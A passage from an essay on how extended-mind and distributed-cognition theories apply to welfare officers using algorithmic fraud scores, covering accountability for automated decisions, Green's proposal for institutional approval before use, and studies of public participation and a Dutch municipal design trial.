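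Gallagher imagines a woman called Alexis who has to judge from evidence whether a claim is legitimate. In one version, she relies on her own sense of fairness. In another, experts tell her which questions to consider. In a third, they also give her the possible answers and the rules for choosing between them. Alexis has less to work out for herself each time, but Gallagher holds that her thinking extends into the legal institution in all three versions. Even in the first, somebody else has set her task and supplied the evidence.

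A welfare officer who uses a fraud model is most like the Alexis who receives answers and rules. Her office gives her a question (is this claim suspicious?), two answers (suspend or pay) and a threshold score. Alexis can read and argue about her rules, but the officer cannot read the rule that produced the score.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected to the example of Otto's notebook on the grounds that being connected to a mind is different from being part of one, and their objection applies here too. Gallagher replies by contrasting a judge's lunch with the rules of evidence. In one study, the share of judges' rulings that were favourable fell from about 65 percent to nearly zero over a session and recovered after a food break. Hunger may have influenced those rulings, but it isn't part of what makes them rulings. Rules of evidence and legal practices are, because legal judgment could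 not exist without them.

This shows that institutions help to define certain judgments, but not that they are part of anyone's mind. The rules of chess, for example, determine what counts as checkmate without being part of either player's mind. By Gallagher's test, the benefit rules are also a much better candidate for a mental institution than the fraud model, which is awkward for an agency that wants to count its software as part of its officers' thinking. Officers could still suspend payments under the statute if the office switched off the model, as they did before it arrived, but not if parliament repealed the statute.

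The other common objection, called cognitive bloat, is that if searching with Google extends someone's mind, then her thinking goes on all over the internet. Gallagher answers that an institution is part of a person's thinking only while she engages with it in the right way. He borrows John Locke's idea that people come to own things by working on them. When a farmer fences in his cattle, the local custom of solving the problem with a fence is part of his thinking, but the poles and wire are not.

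That reply limits when the mind extends, but hardly limits how far. A judge who applies one section of an act relies on the courts that interpreted it, the parliament that passed it and the schools that taught her to read it. The condition "in the right way" has to exclude most of this, and Gallagher does not explain precisely how.

Other philosophers have tried to keep what is plausible in his view while claiming less. *Cognitive integration, enculturated cognition and the socially extended mind* accepts that cultural practices for mental tasks can extend the mind, but distinguishes this from the claim that museums or the law are literally parts of it. *From Notebooks to Institutions* (2020) argues that notebooks and institutions extend thinking in two different senses. According to *Symbiotic cognition as an alternative for socially extended cognition* (2019), defenders of the stronger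 claim worry little about bloat because their position is close to distributed cognition, which avoids it. Under distributed cognition, a whole ministry can count as a thinking system without any official's mind extending across it.

Gallagher argues that institutions can open up some possibilities while blinding people to others. He does not assume that they improve thinking, and he wants critics to examine how they affect it. One of his examples is that people give more to charity after reading about one hungry child than after reading statistics about millions, and charities design their appeals accordingly. Displaying a risk score above a claimant's letter may likewise shape what an officer notices, intentionally or not.

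### The officer as a component

Smart argues in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition* that if a device can be part of a person's thinking, as the extended mind thesis holds, then a person can in principle be part of a device's thinking. In *human-extended machine cognition*, the physical machinery that carries out a machine's cognitive process includes one or more people.

This assumes that machines have cognitive processes. Smart identifies them by adapting Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, so that a machine's process counts as cognitive if we would call it cognitive if it happened in a human head. He accepts that this test will not settle every case, because some processes may be too alien for us to have clear intuitions about. To the objection that computers handle only symbols whose meaning people have assigned, he replies that when people are among the components, some of the system's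 representations are in human brains.

People can contribute to a machine's output without being components of the machine. Smart (2017), in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, discusses Amazon's and Netflix's recommendations, which depend on what customers have bought or watched. The customers make the computer's problem easier, but Smart does not count them as part of the mechanism that solves it. He calls the machine's intelligence *embedded* in its human surroundings. People can also scaffold a machine by helping develop its abilities. The best candidates for components are people inside the processing loop, such as volunteers on a science website whose answers feed into a larger computation.

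Investigators scaffolded the welfare office's fraud model when their old cases were used to train it. If the system cannot read a doctor's handwritten letter, sends it to an officer, and uses her summary to finish calculating the score, she is a component of the system, at least for that claim. An officer who clicks "confirm" on every finished score contributes much less. The law may require her click, but the system would reach the same result without her.

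People can be components of a calculation without being degraded, as the sailors who took bearings on Hutchins's ship were. It becomes a problem when an agency counts such work as human judgment. The officer who summarises the doctor's letter affects the result, but nobody has asked her whether the claimant should lose money.

### Who decides?

The three models describe the same suspension differently.

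| | Distributed cognition | Mental institution | Human-extended machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the thinking | The whole office, including its staff, files, software and procedures | The officer, by means of the office's rules and practices | The scoring system, by means of the officer |
| The officer's part | One contributor among many | The thinker | A processing step |
| Who seems to decide | The office, and no one person in it | The officer, within limits that others set | The system |

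An agency could choose whichever description suited it. It could describe the officer as the thinker when a court asked whether a person had decided, and say that the whole office had produced the decision when a newspaper asked who was to blame. The files, the software and the officer's working day would be the same under both descriptions.

A theory of where thinking happens therefore cannot determine who has the authority to decide. A navy captain, for example, answers for a grounding even if a sailor misread a bearing, because the captain's office carries that responsibility. For the welfare office, asking what happens when the officer disagrees with the score is a more useful test than any of the columns. She has a real part in the decision if her disagreement stops the suspension, but not if it only adds a comment to the file.

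### Can the office understand what none of its staff does?

A group could understand a decision well enough to defend it without any member understanding all of it. Suppose one official knows how the office matches payroll records, another knows why the law counts certain earnings, and a third knows how the threshold was set. If a claimant objects, the office could combine the officials' knowledge, find the mistake and change the decision. We could then reasonably say that the office understood the case, even though no single official did.

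That depends on how the office is organised. The ship's crew could combine its measurements because it plotted every bearing on one chart, where errors became visible. If the payroll official never sees the claimant's letter, and the official who reads the letters cannot ask about payroll, the office has all the necessary facts but cannot use them.

On the ship, the crew divided the understanding, but somebody understood each part. An opaque learned model causes a deeper problem because nobody can explain why it gave a claim a high score. The office cannot supply that missing explanation by coordinating better or adding people, though it may still find independent grounds for the suspension.

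An institution needs less to answer for a decision than to understand it. A department can apologise, repay the money and compensate the claimant even if nobody ever finds out why the software flagged her. These remedies are worth a great deal to her, but they are only part of answering, because an official must still be able to give her reasons for the decision.

### Bureaucracy and missing responsibility

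Bureaucracies divided the understanding of a decision among many people long before they had computers. One clerk registers a claim, another checks the earnings, and a lawyer drafted the rule. Perhaps none of them can explain the whole result. Franz Kafka wrote about people trapped in such systems more than a century ago. *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, applies his name to situations in which a digital bureaucracy traps citizens who cannot find out how to solve the problem it caused.

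The change algorithms bring is partly one of degree. Nouws cites research showing that discretion moves from front-line staff to software designers, who never meet the claimants. Private suppliers may hold another part of the knowledge. Nouws also observes that arbitrary conduct, roughly the use of power without constraint or a chance to contest it, may be spread along a supply chain, so it cannot always be traced to one person or organisation.

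Critics fear that responsibility then disappears, because the officer, the developer, the manager and the minister can each blame another. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. An algorithm adds to the problem because all of them can blame it, even though it cannot be punished.

Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job-seekers receive. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Leaders who talk this way can take credit for the system's successes and blame staff for its failures.

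Grumbach asks who or what is thinking and acting when decisions come from whole assemblages of people and machines. He suggests that we stop lamenting the loss of autonomy and think of autonomy as the ability to keep one's direction within networks of interdependence. This may be good advice for living with search engines, but it doesn't help someone whose rent is due and who needs to know whom to write to.

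States can still assign responsibility, however. Claimants appeal against a department, not the clerk who typed the letter, and courts can order the department to pay even if they cannot identify a culprit. The Australian government settled a class action over Robodebt although no single officer had calculated the debts. But when only the institution is held responsible, taxpayers pay while the people who chose the system may lose nothing. Claimants need an institution that must answer them, and the public also needs to know which officials approved the system and could have stopped it.

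### Approval before use

Green's proposal is meant to hold those officials accountable. He found that reviewers cannot reliably correct algorithms, so instead of relying on human oversight of each decision, he would require *institutional oversight* of the choice to use an algorithm at all. An agency would have to complete a two-stage process before using the algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

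It begins with a written justification. The agency must show that the use does not cross a "red line", for example by violating fundamental rights no matter how accurate the algorithm is. Green places police facial recognition in this category. The agency must then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, openness about the code and training data, and a higher standard of proof when mistakes would do more harm. Green combines the two considerations as follows.

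| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, using the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, using the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

A program that checks savings against a fixed limit could belong in the lower left-hand cell. Suspending someone's income for suspected fraud belongs in the right-hand column, because an officer has to weigh ambiguous evidence against hardship. For that decision, an agency using even an excellent fraud model would still need proof that it improves officers' decisions.

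Green wants that proof to come from experiments before launch. Developers would first run quick, cheap tests of how ordinary people work with the algorithm, and then test the agency's own staff. If staff could not do the oversight the agency planned for them, the agency could not use the system in that form. After launch, the agency would have to keep collecting evidence, for instance on whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

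The other stage is democratic review. Green's model for local governments is an ordinance on surveillance technology that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department must publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting, then approves or rejects the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure of notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts can examine whether it did.

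Green's rule would address the complaint that developers and vendors make political choices without authority. It would also require officials to defend the whole system, as Pamuk demands. It is less certain to protect an individual claimant. A council might approve a fraud model because most voters never expect to be on benefits. Lab tests may also overstate how carefully staff will work with a full caseload. A sensible version of the rule would also require a new review after any major software update.

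### What happened to the public's input

*Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) describes a broader approach, in which the public helps scope, design, adopt and implement an algorithm. This could let people question the algorithm's purpose before an agency spends money on it. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites projects such as WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's outputs closer to local values. It also warns that people may tire of repeated consultations that produce no tangible results.

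In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) used 22 official, community and public-record documents to examine how participation worked in three American places. They argue that agencies tend to record input that fits their existing categories, such as attendance and comments on data security, and filter out the demands that would restrict the agencies most. They call this the *legibility trap*.

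Allegheny County reported six project-specific meetings about its child-protection screening tool. The stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records the tool would score do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Presenters assured attendees that the tool would use only data the county already held. The documents do not record anyone considering whether poverty should count as a sign of risk to a child, although affected families had raised that challenge with researchers.

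Detroit's police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input or council approval. Opponents later spoke at council hearings, where the activist Tawana Petty objected to using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted in 2020 to extend the contract. A 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

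Oakland, California, is the best test of Green's proposal because its law resembles the one in Cambridge. Before approving a technology, the council must consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a power to refuse established in law beforehand, a commission independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual reports. Even so, a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the commission requested. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue such requests.

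The study is good evidence of what institutions write down but weaker evidence of why they acted, because officials may have considered an objection without recording it. Pandey and Saxena also seem to expect too much when they call participation in Detroit's vote "without consequence". People can take part in a fair vote and lose it, and the councillor James Tate argued that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool. The original contract is a clearer failure, since nobody outside the administration could vote on it. Allegheny's consultation is another, since it left out the people with most at stake.

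### A trial in a Dutch municipality

Nouws studied the design process in Dutch public organisations through interviews and observations. The findings suggested that technical experts coordinated most of the work, that staff treated one another as clients and suppliers, and that design choices had little connection with public debate. Nouws also compared four scandals, including Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and traced the harm to two sources in design. Designers can use their power arbitrarily, or they can fail to coordinate, so that the software and the rules around it do not fit together.

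The dissertation's remedy has four principles. A team from different disciplines should be responsible for the whole system, including its procedures, staff and software. The team should set out the design and the reasons for it in a standard form. Politicians and designers should respond to each other's work in a structured exchange. Checks and balances should stop any group of designers from dominating.

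Nouws tried this out with a few councillors and officials in one municipality, who designed an imaginary system for paying an allowance. In the opening session, the councillors wrote four goals and four constraints, and ranked humane treatment of citizens above the system's practical purpose. The officials then mapped two possible systems, one that paid people automatically and one that made them apply. They recommended a combination, which they had not mapped. The councillors agreed but sent back eight questions, and the officials saw no reason to change their advice.

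The maps helped the officials to understand one another. For example, a policy specialist seems to have assumed that staff would check applications by hand until colleagues explained that there were too many. The councillors felt they had more influence than usual, but one said she still lacked the information to decide with confidence. The officials worried that politicians would interfere in their work. The exchange was supposed to encourage each group to revise its proposals in response to the other's, but neither did.

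Nouws calls the trial exploratory, and it was very small. Only two councillors and two officials completed the final questionnaire, and nothing they designed would affect anyone, so the trial cannot show that the method prevents harm. Citizens did not take part because Nouws assumed that councillors would speak for them. Their absence matters most because the officials trusted the objection procedure to catch the system's mistakes, but never worked out in detail how citizens would object or how automation would affect the procedure.
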